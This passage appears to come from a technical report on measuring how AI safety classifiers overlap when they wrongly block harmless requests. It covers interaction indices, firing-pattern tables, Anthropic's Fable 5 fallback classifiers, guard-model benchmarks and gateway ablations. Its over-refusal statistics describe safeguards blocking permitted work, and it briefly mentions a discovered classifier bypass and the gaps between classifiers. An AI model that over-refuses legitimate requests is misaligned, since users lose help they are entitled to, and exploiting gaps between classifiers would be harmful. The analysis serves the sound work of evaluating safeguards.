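Requests that trigger many filters have a large effect on the index summed over all pairs. If ten filters fire on one request, that request adds −1/9 to the index for each of the 45 pairs, or −5 in total, even though only one request was wrongly blocked.

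### Indices that add up to the total

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to keep the sum correct. The operator first chooses the largest group size to report. If that size is two, a single filter's number is its cost when it runs alone, and a pair's number is

(2/n) × sum over every S without i or j of [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

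where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| items from n − 1. The result is 100, 110 and 80 for the single filters, and −40, −30 and −60 for the pairs, which add up to 160. The group of three's dividend of 30 has gone to the three pairs in equal parts.

An axiom called interaction distribution distinguishes this index from others. It assigns the joint effect of a larger group only to groups of the largest size reported, never to single filters. In an any-filter system, each filter's single figure is therefore its own count of firings. The filters fired 290 times on harmless requests, and subtracting the 130 duplicate firings leaves 160 wrong blocks.

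In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object that this favours the largest groups too much, because the figures for single filters leave out everything that happens when other filters are on. Their index uses weighted least squares to fit figures for filters and pairs to the number of blocks in every configuration, while matching the full system exactly. In the running example, its figures predict every configuration of one or two filters to within 5 blocks. The Shapley-Taylor figures are exact for single filters but 10 blocks too high for every pair.

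| Index | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 100 | 110 | 80 | −50 | −40 | −70 | 30 | 160 |
| Shapley shares and interactions | 65 | 60 | 35 | −35 | −25 | −55 | 30 | 75 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 100 | 110 | 80 | −40 | −30 | −60 | – | 160 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 95 | 105 | 75 | −35 | −25 | −55 | – | 160 |

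### Reading the sign

A negative interaction between two filters usually means that they wrongly block some of the same requests. The operator has to fix both filters to let those requests through. No pair can have a positive interaction in an any-filter system, because a second filter never makes the first one block more.

A positive interaction means that two filters block some requests only together, as happens when a system adds up scores. With a threshold of 5, the 3-point and 2-point rules have an interaction of +1 for each harmless request that matches only those two. Repairing either rule unblocks these requests, so the operator can choose the easier repair.

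Both signs can occur on one request. If a request matches a 3-point rule and two 2-point rules, the 3-point rule has an interaction of +½ with each of the others, because the score reaches 5 only with the 3-point rule and at least one 2-point rule. The two 2-point rules have an interaction of −½, because either one is enough when combined with the 3-point rule.

Lowering the threshold to 4 lets any two of the three rules block the request, and all three pairwise interactions become zero even though the rules are not independent. For any pair, blocking takes both rules when the third is off (+1), but either one is enough when the third is on (−1), and these two values average to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the same case, a majority vote among three, as evidence against the Shapley interaction index. Their own index gives each pair +⅓, which fits the fact that no rule can block alone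 but doesn't show that the pair is redundant when the third rule is on.

The sign is harder to interpret when one filter changes another's behaviour. In He's test of an assistant for building regulations, the retrieval and generation layers have a Shapley interaction of −6, measured in correct answers lost. The value is negative because the retrieval layer rescues more answers when the generation layer is on, not because the layers duplicate each other.

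### Firing-pattern tables and UpSet plots

For an any-filter system, a simpler way to report overlap is to publish the table of firing patterns, which contains all the information in the indices. The seven dividends can be calculated from the seven pattern counts, and vice versa. For example, A and B both fire on 50 requests and all three filters fire on 30, so A and B fire without C on 20. Grabisch and colleagues show that a full set of Shapley interactions also converts to dividends and back.

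A report that stops at pairs loses information. Suppose the log changed as follows:

| Firing pattern | Running example | Changed log |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 40 | 45 |
| B only | 20 | 25 |
| C only | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | 20 | 10 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 |
| B and C | 40 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 45 |

Both logs give the same six Shapley-Taylor figures, yet removing the keyword list would release no requests in the first log and five in the second. Pairwise agreement statistics have the same limit. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guardrails pair by pair, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agree at 0.604, while Llama-Guard agrees with them at only 0.340 and 0.301. Llama-Guard is the outlier, but these figures don't determine how many sentences set off all three guardrails.

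The table is also easier to use. The entry "B and C: 40" means that 40 harmless requests will stay blocked until someone repairs both filters, a number that neither −55 nor −60 gives.

With more filters, an UpSet plot can replace the table. Lex, Gehlenborg and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *UpSet* because Venn diagrams become hard to read beyond three or four sets. In a published six-set diagram of plant genes, some of the largest overlaps occupy very small areas. An UpSet plot has a column for each set and a row for each combination, with filled cells marking the sets involved and a bar showing the combination's size. Lex and colleagues report that it can handle 20 to 30 sets, depending on the data. If the rows for the running example were sorted by size, the top two would be "A only" and "B and C", with 40 requests each.

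The software may need the right setting. *FLAME*, a web tool for comparing lists of genes, has a "distinct intersections" mode, which corresponds to firing patterns, and an "intersections" mode, which can count an item in several combinations. In "intersections" mode, the bar for A and B would show 50 instead of 20.

In *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots*, McNutt, McCracken and colleagues (2025) ran the first user study of UpSet plots, with 83 sighted participants. Participants could answer factual questions from the plots with little training, and they did significantly better when the plot came with a text description. The study didn't test decisions such as which filter to repair. McNutt and colleagues also found that 18 of 80 published plots left out set sizes, which can mislead readers. For filters, this means printing each filter's total number of wrong firings beside the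 plot, because 40 shared blocks are half of the keyword list's total but only about a third of B's.

### Too many terms, rival indices and negative costs

Ten filters form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups, and twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. A report that lists every group would be too long to read. Reporting only pairs keeps it manageable, but has the drawback already described. A table of firing patterns grows more slowly in practice because many possible combinations never occur, as McNutt and colleagues note of set data generally. It also can't have more rows than there are blocked requests. The operator can list the ten most common patterns and combine the rest.

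A more serious objection is that the choice of index is partly arbitrary. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies its axioms, but *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that the corresponding axioms for interactions, including the requirement that the figures add up to the total, don't single out one index. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that averaging the Shapley-Taylor calculation over orders that aren't equally likely produces further indices whose figures still add up to the total.

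The choice of index can change which pair of filters appears to overlap more. Suppose one pair wrongly blocks 10 of the same inputs, and no other filter blocks them. Another pair wrongly blocks 16 of the same inputs, and a third filter blocks all 16 too. The Shapley interaction indices are −10 for the first pair and −8 for the second, so the first pair appears to overlap more. The Shapley-Taylor indices are −10 and about −10.7, so the second pair does.

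Outside any-filter systems, different indices can even give the same interaction opposite signs. Tsai and colleagues give the example of 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the true loss. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair a positive value because it assigns zero to individuals and so has to divide the whole output among the pairs.

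The indices disagree less in an any-filter system, because every index here gives each pair a value of zero or less. The operator can choose among them by purpose: Shapley-Taylor for an attribution that starts from each filter's own count, the Shapley interaction index for measuring how one filter's share depends on another filter, and Faith-Shap for approximating untested configurations.

Negative entries are mainly a presentation problem. A manager who sees "B and C: −60" might conclude that running the two filters together saves 60 users from a wrong block. Reporting the overlap as "duplicate firings: 60" and subtracting it from the filters' individual counts prevents this misreading. A firing-pattern table also avoids it, because the table has no negative entries.

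### When an index is worth computing

The table is enough for a handful of independent filters that can each block an input on their own. An index becomes useful when there are so many filters that listing even the common patterns takes several pages. A grid of pairwise interactions for 20 filters fits on one page and shows which teams should plan repairs together.

An interaction index is more useful for systems that add up scores, because a list of the rules that matched a request doesn't show which rules substitute for each other and which block only in combination. The sign of the index shows this. Calculating it separately for each request is preferable, so that positive and negative values don't cancel.

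The third use is for filters that affect each other. The operator can compute their interactions from live runs of every configuration. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did this for five components of language-model agents, using all 32 combinations. It found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. A system that blocks when any filter fires can't produce such a case in its count of blocks. The interference between components also reversed between models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so an operator who changes the underlying model should measure again.

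### Software

The most complete tool is the Python package shapiq. Muschalik and colleagues list 18 indices and related concepts that it can compute exactly, including all those in the table above. PyPI's *shapiq* page lists a recent release, version 1.8.0, dated 20 October 2026. The package's examples use a variant called k-SII, which subtracts half of each pair's interaction from each member's Shapley share. In the running example, A's figure is 65 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 95. All the filters' figures match Faith-Shap here, though the two indices can differ with more filters. Version 1.8.0 fixed an error that applied the k-SII conversion twice in ProxySPEX, an approximation method in the package, so operators should rerun k-SII analyses that used ProxySPEX in earlier versions.

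Exact computation needs the amount of over-blocking under every configuration, or 65,536 values for 16 filters. With more filters, sampling methods can help when each value requires a live test. Permutation-IQ, a method from May 2026 listed by the German research centre MCML, estimates Shapley interactions by sampling what single members add. If only the dividends are needed, the Python package tucoopy has a function that computes them.

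An any-filter system with complete logs needs none of this, because a short script can go through the blocked harmless requests and add −1/(k − 1) to every pair of filters that fired. *UpSetR*, an R package for drawing UpSet plots, can take the same log as input, with a row for each request and a yes-or-no column for each filter.

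## How much do deployed filters overlap on harmless content?

In an any-filter system, the choice of method matters only if filters fire on the same harmless requests. Without overlap, exactly one filter would cause each wrong block, and removing it would release the request whatever else was running. Each filter's unique cost, main effect and Shapley share would therefore all equal the number of harmless requests it fired on, and every interaction would be zero. In the running example, the methods give the keyword list values from 0 to 80 only because a classifier also fires on everything the list catches.

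How much deployed filters overlap on harmless content determines whether an operator needs more than a count of how often each filter fires. There is little public evidence on this overlap, because developers and platforms publish error rates for single filters or whole systems and rarely count the harmless inputs that trigger two filters at once. The published rates alone still support some conclusions.

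### What single rates reveal

An any-filter system blocks everything its noisiest filter blocks, so its total rate of wrong blocks can't be lower than the largest single rate. It also can't be higher than the sum of the rates, which it reaches when the filters never overlap. With pᵢ for the share of harmless requests on which filter i fires,

largest pᵢ ≤ total rate ≤ sum of all pᵢ (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

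Five filters that each wrongly fire on 2% of harmless requests together block between 2% and 10% of them, depending on how much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, the total is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

Independent filters have a combined block rate close to the upper limit because filters with low error rates rarely overlap by chance. If two independent filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, both fire on only 0.04% of them, or one in fifty of each filter's wrong blocks. Heavy overlap needs a common cause, such as the shared trigger words and training data described earlier. In the running example, independent filters would block about 287 of the 10,000 requests. The actual filters block 160, so they overlap far more than they would by chance.

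An operator who knows the total can also work backwards. Let S be the sum of the filters' own counts, T the number of harmless requests blocked, and n the number of filters. The difference S − T is the number of duplicate firings. A request that sets off two filters adds one duplicate, and a request that sets off all n adds n − 1, so

(S − T) / (n − 1) ≤ requests that set off more than one filter ≤ S − T

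The running example has 290 − 160 = 130 duplicates, so between 65 and 130 requests are shared. The true number is 100. This calculation doesn't need a joint log, but every filter still has to finish its check for its own count to be right.

### The Claude Fable 5 classifiers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor). Fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that fallbacks would sometimes affect harmless requests.

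The 5% figure is an upper limit for the whole system, and it includes requests that the policy meant to catch. No single classifier can have caused fallbacks in more than 5% of sessions, but the figure fits equally well whether three classifiers always fire together or never do.

The overlap also depends on what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Even with identical classifiers, a service used mainly by biologists would have a different mix of firing patterns from one used mainly by programmers.

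A fourth safeguard covers help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Switching it off could therefore release at most about 0.03% of requests, so its overlap with other classifiers hardly affects the total.

Anthropic has changed the larger classifiers several times since launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new cybersecurity classifier closed a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, at the cost of flagging benign coding and debugging more often. In August the company narrowed the biology classifier, and in September it loosened the cybersecurity safeguards for the next model, Fable 5.1. The published figures have different units:

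| Safeguard | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| All classifiers at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback |
| Frontier model development | About 0.03% | Traffic |
| Biology, August update | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks across product surfaces |
| Cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Interventions per Claude Code session |

These figures can't be added together or subtracted from one another. Even the 85% figure has been described in two ways. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would be nearly equivalent if almost all the earlier fallbacks were harmless questions of that kind. Otherwise they refer to different quantities, and only the second is strictly about over-blocking.

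The cybersecurity figure combines fewer filter errors with a change of policy. Anthropic describes it both as 60% fewer false positives and as around 60% fewer interventions, and attributes part of the fall to a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. The earlier policy blocked that work deliberately, so those blocks weren't over-blocking at the time. In the model's system card, Anthropic confirms that false positives are lower than at Fable 5's launch, but adds that the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

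### What a fall in fallbacks implies about biology's share

Outsiders may try to use a large change to one classifier as a natural experiment to infer what share of all fallbacks it caused. In an invented example, a service has 1,000 fallbacks. Its biology classifier then stops firing on 85% of the requests it used to flag, and 490 fallbacks remain. If no other classifier had flagged any of the requests that the biology classifier stopped flagging, those requests are the 510 fallbacks that disappeared, so it originally fired on 510 / 0.85 = 600 of the 1,000.

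If classifiers overlap, dividing the fall in the total by 0.85 gives only a minimum for the biology classifier's own count. For example, if another classifier still blocks a tenth of the requests that the biology classifier let go, the fall of 510 is only nine-tenths of those requests, and the biology classifier must have fired on about 667. Both percentages must also describe the same traffic. Anthropic's 85% covers several product surfaces, so pairing it with a total for one app could give a wrong share even without overlap.

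Counting fallbacks by label can also overstate the benefit of fixing one classifier and make another look worse. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks are labeled "biology", and 100 of those requests also trigger the cybersecurity classifier. An update stops the biology classifier from firing on 850 requests, including those 100. Biology fallbacks drop by 85%, but only 750 requests get through. The other 100 still fall back, now labeled "cybersecurity", so the cybersecurity team's figures worsen even though its classifier hasn't changed.

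### One category per refusal

Customers can't check for this, because each refusal comes with a single category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five for programmers who use its API: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. The field holds one of these names or nothing. A request that sets off two classifiers looks the same as a request that sets off one. (The model's own refusals arrive with the same stop reason as classifier blocks, as Anthropic notes in its billing guide.)

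The choice of category determines which model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, this is currently Opus 5 for biology and frontier model development, Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, and no model for reasoning extraction. The category also determines whether Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output. It charges if the category is biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction, but not if it is cybersecurity or general harms. If a student's question about a virus payload set off both the biology and the cybersecurity classifiers, the student would pay for such a refusal only if it was labeled biology.

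Anthropic bases this rule on the low volumes of false positives in the billed categories as of September 2026, so it measures wrong blocks by category. If those measurements also use one label per request, they have the same weakness as first-to-fire credit.

Fallbacks also carry over to later messages. In the API, later requests that allow fallbacks generally skip Fable and go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. One wrong firing can thus downgrade a dozen harmless messages, and the log has a firing pattern only for the first. An operator would count this as one error when counting by session but twelve when counting by message. The two counts can rank the classifiers differently if one tends to fire early in long conversations.

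### Guard models and the same harmless prompts

Guard models are stand-alone classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that developers can use to screen the inputs or outputs of any language model. Researchers routinely run many guards on the same test prompts, which would let them count how often several guards misclassify the same prompt, but they tend to report each guard's results separately.

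Arbiter wrongly blocks 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and LR-Guard wrongly blocks 4.0%. A system that ran both would wrongly block between 4.8% of the prompts, if Arbiter also blocked every harmless prompt that LR-Guard did, and 8.8%, if the two filters had no errors in common.

NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on this set in more detail, grouping the prompts by how many of these trigger words they contain. The percentages imply 113 prompts per group.

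| Guard | Wrongly flagged, one trigger word | Wrongly flagged, three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 1 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 |

Four guards make more errors as trigger words accumulate, which suggests that they react to the same thing, though they may do so on different prompts. With three trigger words, the six guards together would block between 12 and 20 of the 113 prompts, or 10.6% to 17.7%.

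A list of the harmless prompts that Granite and Qwen3Guard each flagged would be good evidence for or against a shared cause, even with so few errors. If the two filters erred independently, they would have less than one error in common on average, and the chance that all four of Qwen3Guard's errors would be among Granite's 12 would be below 1 in 10,000.

A guard's results on one test set poorly predict its overlap with other guards on another. ShieldGemma makes no errors on NotInject, so its errors can't overlap with any other guard's there. But *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guard models on prompts, models' written reasoning and final answers, finds that the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 block large amounts of safe content. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that LR-Guard's over-blocking rate is 4.0% on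 XSTest and 9.05% on WildJailbreak.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) ran three guards from different developers on the same 13 public datasets. The average false-positive rates were 10% for Granite Guardian, 7% for Qwen3Guard and 6% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. A system that blocks whenever any of the three fires would have an average rate between 10% and 23%, depending on how much their false positives overlap. Complete overlap is unlikely, because the guards differ in which inputs they get wrong, which is why *CorrectGuard* trains a separate error predictor for each. The results table gives only each guard's own error rates, but the verdicts behind it would be enough to count how often each combination of guards fires.

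Raw agreement scores are a poor measure of how much two guards' false positives overlap, because they also count the prompts that both guards pass. If two guards each wrongly flag 2% of harmless prompts, they agree on 96% of all harmless prompts when they never flag the same one, and on 100% when they flag exactly the same ones.

### A combined rate and a proof of overlap

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) comes closer to a joint measurement. It tested defences around one language model and counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whichever component was responsible. On 100 harmless prompts, the undefended model refused 8%. A guard model raised this to 26%, as did a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a prompt that primes the model to refuse raised it to 39%. Six safeguards together, excluding the guard model,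 left 56% unanswered.

The combined rate of 56% is well above the highest single rate, so the other safeguards make some errors that the worst one doesn't. The amount of overlap is harder to work out from these figures, because each single rate includes the model's own refusals. Two keyword-style filters, for example, had rates of 8% even though they blocked no harmless prompts. Adding up the single rates and subtracting 56% would count the same eight refusals as overlap among filters that never fired.

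The study also used 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a test set of harmless requests that look risky. The priming prompt left 86% of them unanswered, and the guard model 35%. These add up to 121%, so at least 21% of the prompts went unanswered under both. The undefended model refused 16%. Assuming it refuses the same prompts each time, at least 5% of the prompts are ones that it answers and both safeguards block.

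This is one of the few cases in which the filters' individual rates are high enough to prove that two safeguards overlap. In ordinary traffic, where each filter might wrongly block 1% or 2%, the same calculation gives a minimum overlap of zero. Even here, the minimum does not prove a common cause, because independent errors at these high rates would coincide on about 30% of the prompts.

### Overlap with documents attached

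Most of these tests use bare prompts, but deployed classifiers often check much more than the prompt. The Fable classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such material affects five guards by attaching five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and comparing the guards' verdicts with and without the passages.

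The passages flipped the verdict on the query in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across guards. When the guards judged a model's answer instead, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. One passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and further passages added few.

These queries were harmful, so most of the flips were new misses and the percentages don't measure over-blocking. But She and colleagues found that guards change their verdicts on safe queries too. The guards also differed in where they were unstable. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five on queries but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers. Two guards that wrongly flag the same bare question may therefore disagree once the system attaches a document, so an operator should measure overlap on inputs in the form the filters receive.

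### Content moderation and spam filters

Social media platforms disclose more about individual decisions than AI services do. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain each removal or restriction to the user and submit the explanation to a public database. Each entry in this DSA Transparency Database has one main category of violation and an optional field for additional categories. It also records whether the platform used automation to find the content and whether it used automation to decide on it.

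The additional categories can't be used to measure how much filters overlap on wrong blocks. They list the grounds the platform gave, but one classifier can supply two grounds, and two classifiers can supply the same one. An empty field may mean that the content broke only one rule or that the platform stopped checking after it found one violation. The entries also cover decisions that the platform considered correct when it made them, so a researcher studying harmless content would have to link them to decisions that the platform later reversed.

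The DSA also requires platforms to report error indicators for their automated tools and how many complaints led to a reversal. These totals are useful for the limits described above, but readers can't tell from them how many of the reversed decisions came from more than one filter.

On Reddit, volunteer moderators write their own rules for a tool called AutoModerator, which can remove posts that contain certain words or come from new accounts. Several people may add rules over the years, so one post can easily match two rules, for example when a new user's post contains a listed word. There seems to be no public site-wide count of how often acceptable posts match more than one rule. Moderators could produce a count for their own community by running each text rule separately over an archive of posts, including posts they approved after a removal.

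The email filter SpamAssassin is the best model for measuring overlap. Its rules add points to a message, and volunteers test them on mail that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The test logs list every rule that matched each message, and the project's analysis software can report how often messages that match one rule also match another. Because the legitimate mail is separate, developers can measure overlap on harmless messages alone.

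SpamAssassin blocks on a total score, so two rules can overlap on thousands of legitimate messages without causing one wrong block. Its figures also come from volunteers' mail, which isn't typical of everyone's mail and is even less representative of requests to a chatbot. The figures should therefore be applied to other filters with caution, but the practice of testing every rule on a collection of harmless inputs that people have already sorted does carry over.

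### Who decides that a block was wrong

Every count of over-blocking depends on labels that mark blocked inputs as harmless. Operators get these labels from user complaints, audits by trained reviewers, or a second model. Each source can distort the measured overlap between filters as well as the error count.

Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect. Anthropic asks users to report blocks that seem unrelated to its listed categories and uses the reports to narrow the classifiers. But people complain only about blocks they notice and care about. The safeguard for frontier model development originally weakened Fable 5's answers without telling the user, so nobody could have complained about a particular intervention. Anthropic soon abandoned this design. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that invisibility had allowed narrower targeting with very few false positives but was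 "the wrong tradeoff". Even when the fallback to a weaker model is visible, users may not report it if the answer is good enough.

Professional users probably complain more than casual ones. If security engineers report wrong blocks five times as often as students, a cybersecurity classifier will look worse than a biology classifier with the same number of errors.

Appeals are likely to understate overlap, because reviewers may trust a block more when several filters fired. Suppose one in five users appeals in the running example, and reviewers overturn nine in ten of the wrong blocks caused by one filter but only six in ten of those caused by several. They would overturn about 11 single-filter blocks and 12 shared ones. Shared blocks would then appear to make up 53% of the errors, when the true figure is 63%. These rates are invented and show only the direction of the bias. An operator could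 check for it by hiding from reviewers how many filters fired.

The share of removals that a platform reverses also differs from a false-positive rate, because its denominator is blocked items rather than all harmless items. A platform with little harmful content can have a low false-positive rate and still reverse a large share of its blocks.

An audit doesn't depend on who complains, because reviewers label a random sample of requests. Sampling from all traffic is inefficient when errors are rare, since 1,000 harmless requests from the running example would include only about 16 wrong blocks. Reviewers learn more by sampling blocked requests. With 200 confirmed wrong blocks, they could estimate the share that set off only B and C, which is 25% in the example, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

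The sample has to come from a list that includes each request only once. If auditors instead draw at random from the filters' separate logs, a request that set off three filters has three chances of being selected. In the running example, the logs have 290 entries, and 230 of them belong to requests that set off more than one filter. Auditors would estimate the shared part of the errors at 79% instead of 63%. Dividing each sampled request's weight by the number of filters that fired on it corrects the estimate.

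Reviewers also need to know what the policy was meant to allow. Anthropic's August post counts blocks in its safety margin as false positives, while the Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block". A reviewer could read the second definition as excluding the margin. The choice of definition affects the measured overlap because neighbouring classifiers' margins are most likely to overlap on borderline requests.

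### Second models as judges

Sometimes no one is allowed to read the inputs. At launch, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to find false positives. Its newer system for businesses, described in the Fable 5.1 announcement, keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and by default leaves any human review to the customer. An operator who can't read the inputs can still have a model label them.

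Faulkner and colleagues tested this approach with an evaluator that receives an input and a guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. The evaluator learns from labelled public data, and they always tested it on a dataset it hadn't seen. The most successful versions prompted GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten labelled examples. Granite Guardian's verdicts were right 58% of the time, and the best evaluator correctly judged whether they were right in 84% of cases. The figures were 68% and 79% for Qwen3Guard, and 69% and 83% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

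These results are encouraging for error detection in general, but they are weaker evidence about over-blocking. The three guards missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless ones, so the evaluators may have succeeded mostly by spotting misses. When Granite's best evaluator called a verdict wrong, it was right about three times in four, so an operator who accepted its labels unchecked would count many correct verdicts as errors.

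Faulkner and colleagues also found failures that several evaluators shared, which is the most worrying result for measuring overlap. If the word "kill" misleads a keyword list, a classifier and the evaluator, the evaluator will approve wrong blocks in exactly the cases where several filters fired. The log will then show less overlap on harmless content than there is. People should label at least a sample of the requests on which several filters and the evaluator all agree.

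The benefit nearly disappears under a stricter privacy rule that bars even a model from reading the text. When the evaluator had only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each input, it did at most 3 percentage points better than simply assuming every verdict is right, and for Qwen3Guard it did slightly worse than that assumption.

### The missing count

Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the guard comparisons above give the number of harmless requests on which two or more filters fired. No large AI service appears to publish this number for live traffic, so there is no sound basis for estimating a typical overlap rate. The 63% in the running example is invented and can't be used as an estimate.

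A firing-pattern table for a labelled random sample would show how often filters overlap on harmless content. Anthropic's five refusal categories allow 31 patterns, which would fit on one page, and many would probably be empty. Readers would also need to know how the operator chose and labelled the sample, whether every filter finished its check, and whether the unit is a message or a conversation. The simplest change for API customers would be to list every category that fired instead of only one.

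Operators may hesitate to publish details that help attackers look for gaps between classifiers. A table restricted to harmless requests reveals less than one for attacks, and an operator who considers even that too risky could publish only the share of wrong blocks on which more than one filter fired. In an any-filter system, this is the share of the total that removing filters one at a time leaves unassigned. If it were 2%, the methods could give only slightly different totals, and each filter's own count would be enough for most purposes.

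## Does removing one filter change what the others do?

A complete firing-pattern table records what each filter did while all of them were running. To calculate each filter's unique contribution to over-blocking, main effect or Shapley share from the table, an operator must assume that each filter would give the same verdicts with another one switched off. This assumption is safe for classifiers that read the same request separately. It can fail when one stage affects what another receives, and both Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot defence and He's building-regulations assistant showed signs of this.

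### Four ways to switch off one stage

The most thorough test of the assumption used BARBICAN, a gateway that screens traffic between language models and outside tools. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, whose research group built it, ran 25,000 prompts through it and recorded every stage's verdict on each one. With every stage on, the gateway wrongly blocked 520 of the 12,500 harmless prompts.

BARBICAN is a routed chain. Its earlier stages settle the clearer cases and send 7,453 prompts to an arbitration stage, a small classifier. The gateway blocks every prompt the classifier labels "malicious". It also blocks prompts labeled "harmless" unless a separate release rule lets them through.

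Papers use the word "ablation" for four different experiments on such a stage:

- Deletion switches the stage off, and its prompts go wherever the rest of the system sends them.
- Substitution keeps the stage in place but overwrites its verdict with a constant, either always "malicious" or always "harmless".
- Repair corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else.
- Transplant puts a different, separately validated classifier in the same position.

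| Experiment on the arbitration stage | Decisions changed | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 520 |
| Deletion, its prompts allowed | 674 | 519 |
| Deletion, its prompts left unresolved | 135 | 520 |
| Deletion, using the gateway's own fallback | 12 | 520 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | 12 | 520 |
| Substitution, always "harmless" | 140 | 520 |
| Repair | 55 | 520 |
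| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 | 520 |

The effect of deleting the stage depends on how the gateway is set to handle the 7,453 prompts that the stage would have judged. If the gateway allows them, a later check on allowed prompts blocks 6,767 of them anyway. The other 686 get through, but 12 of those got through before, so 674 decisions change. If the gateway leaves the prompts unresolved, it blocks most of them by default. If it uses its built-in fallback for a missing classifier, it treats them all as malicious, which changes only 12 decisions.

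Fixing the classifier's verdict to "malicious" blocks the 12 prompts that the classifier had released, and fixing it to "harmless" releases 140 more. The verdict can therefore change the outcome for only these 152 prompts, all of which are attacks.

The classifier has no effect on wrong blocks. About 237 harmless prompts reach it, and the gateway blocks every one, which accounts for 46% of the 520. The transplanted classifier correctly judged 202 of these prompts harmless, but the gateway released none of them. A log that attributed these blocks to the arbitration stage would lead the operator to retrain a classifier when the release rule needs changing.

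Another defence, SafeHarness, has the same limitation for a simpler reason. It runs a language model only after a text pattern has matched, and either one can flag the input, so the model can never clear the pattern's flag. None of the 19 defences in Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's survey used constant substitution, which would show that such a stage cannot change the result.

### When "off" decides whether over-blocking rises or falls

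How "off" is defined hardly changes how many harmless prompts BARBICAN blocks, but it matters a great deal in a second chain, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated from the stored scores of public classifiers. In that chain, Prompt Guard 2 sorts the same 25,000 prompts, and Llama Guard 3 classifies the uncertain ones. The full chain wrongly blocks 11.86% of harmless prompts. An operator who removes Llama Guard 3 could report that this rate falls to 6.10%, if the chain then allows the uncertain prompts, or rises to 20.90%, if the chain blocks them.

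Their counts also show which part of the chain causes the wrong blocks. About 1,850 harmless prompts reach Llama Guard 3.

- The chain releases 1,130 of them.
- It blocks 101 because Llama Guard 3 judged them malicious. A "harmless" verdict would have released them.
- It blocks the remaining 619 whatever the verdict, because the release rule doesn't let them through.

Deleting the classifier and allowing its prompts releases 720 harmless prompts, the sum of the last two groups. Retraining the classifier could release at most 101. The other 619 need a looser release rule, and some may also need a better classifier.

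For any routed filter, an operator can find this limit by fixing its verdict to "harmless" and counting the harmless inputs that get through. The count holds for other verdicts only if decisions on inputs that never reach that filter don't depend on it, and the system carries no information from one input to the next.

The limit also depends on what earlier stages pass on. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reran old versions of BARBICAN whose similarity memory, a store of known attack patterns, still contained entries from the test prompts. In those versions, thousands of harmless prompts depended on the arbitration stage's verdict. The false-positive rate rose from 43.20% to 64.52% when a fault in how that stage read text entered the code. After the developers cleaned the memory, the rate was about 4.2%, and correcting the same fault changed none of the false positives.

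### Savings that add up and losses that don't

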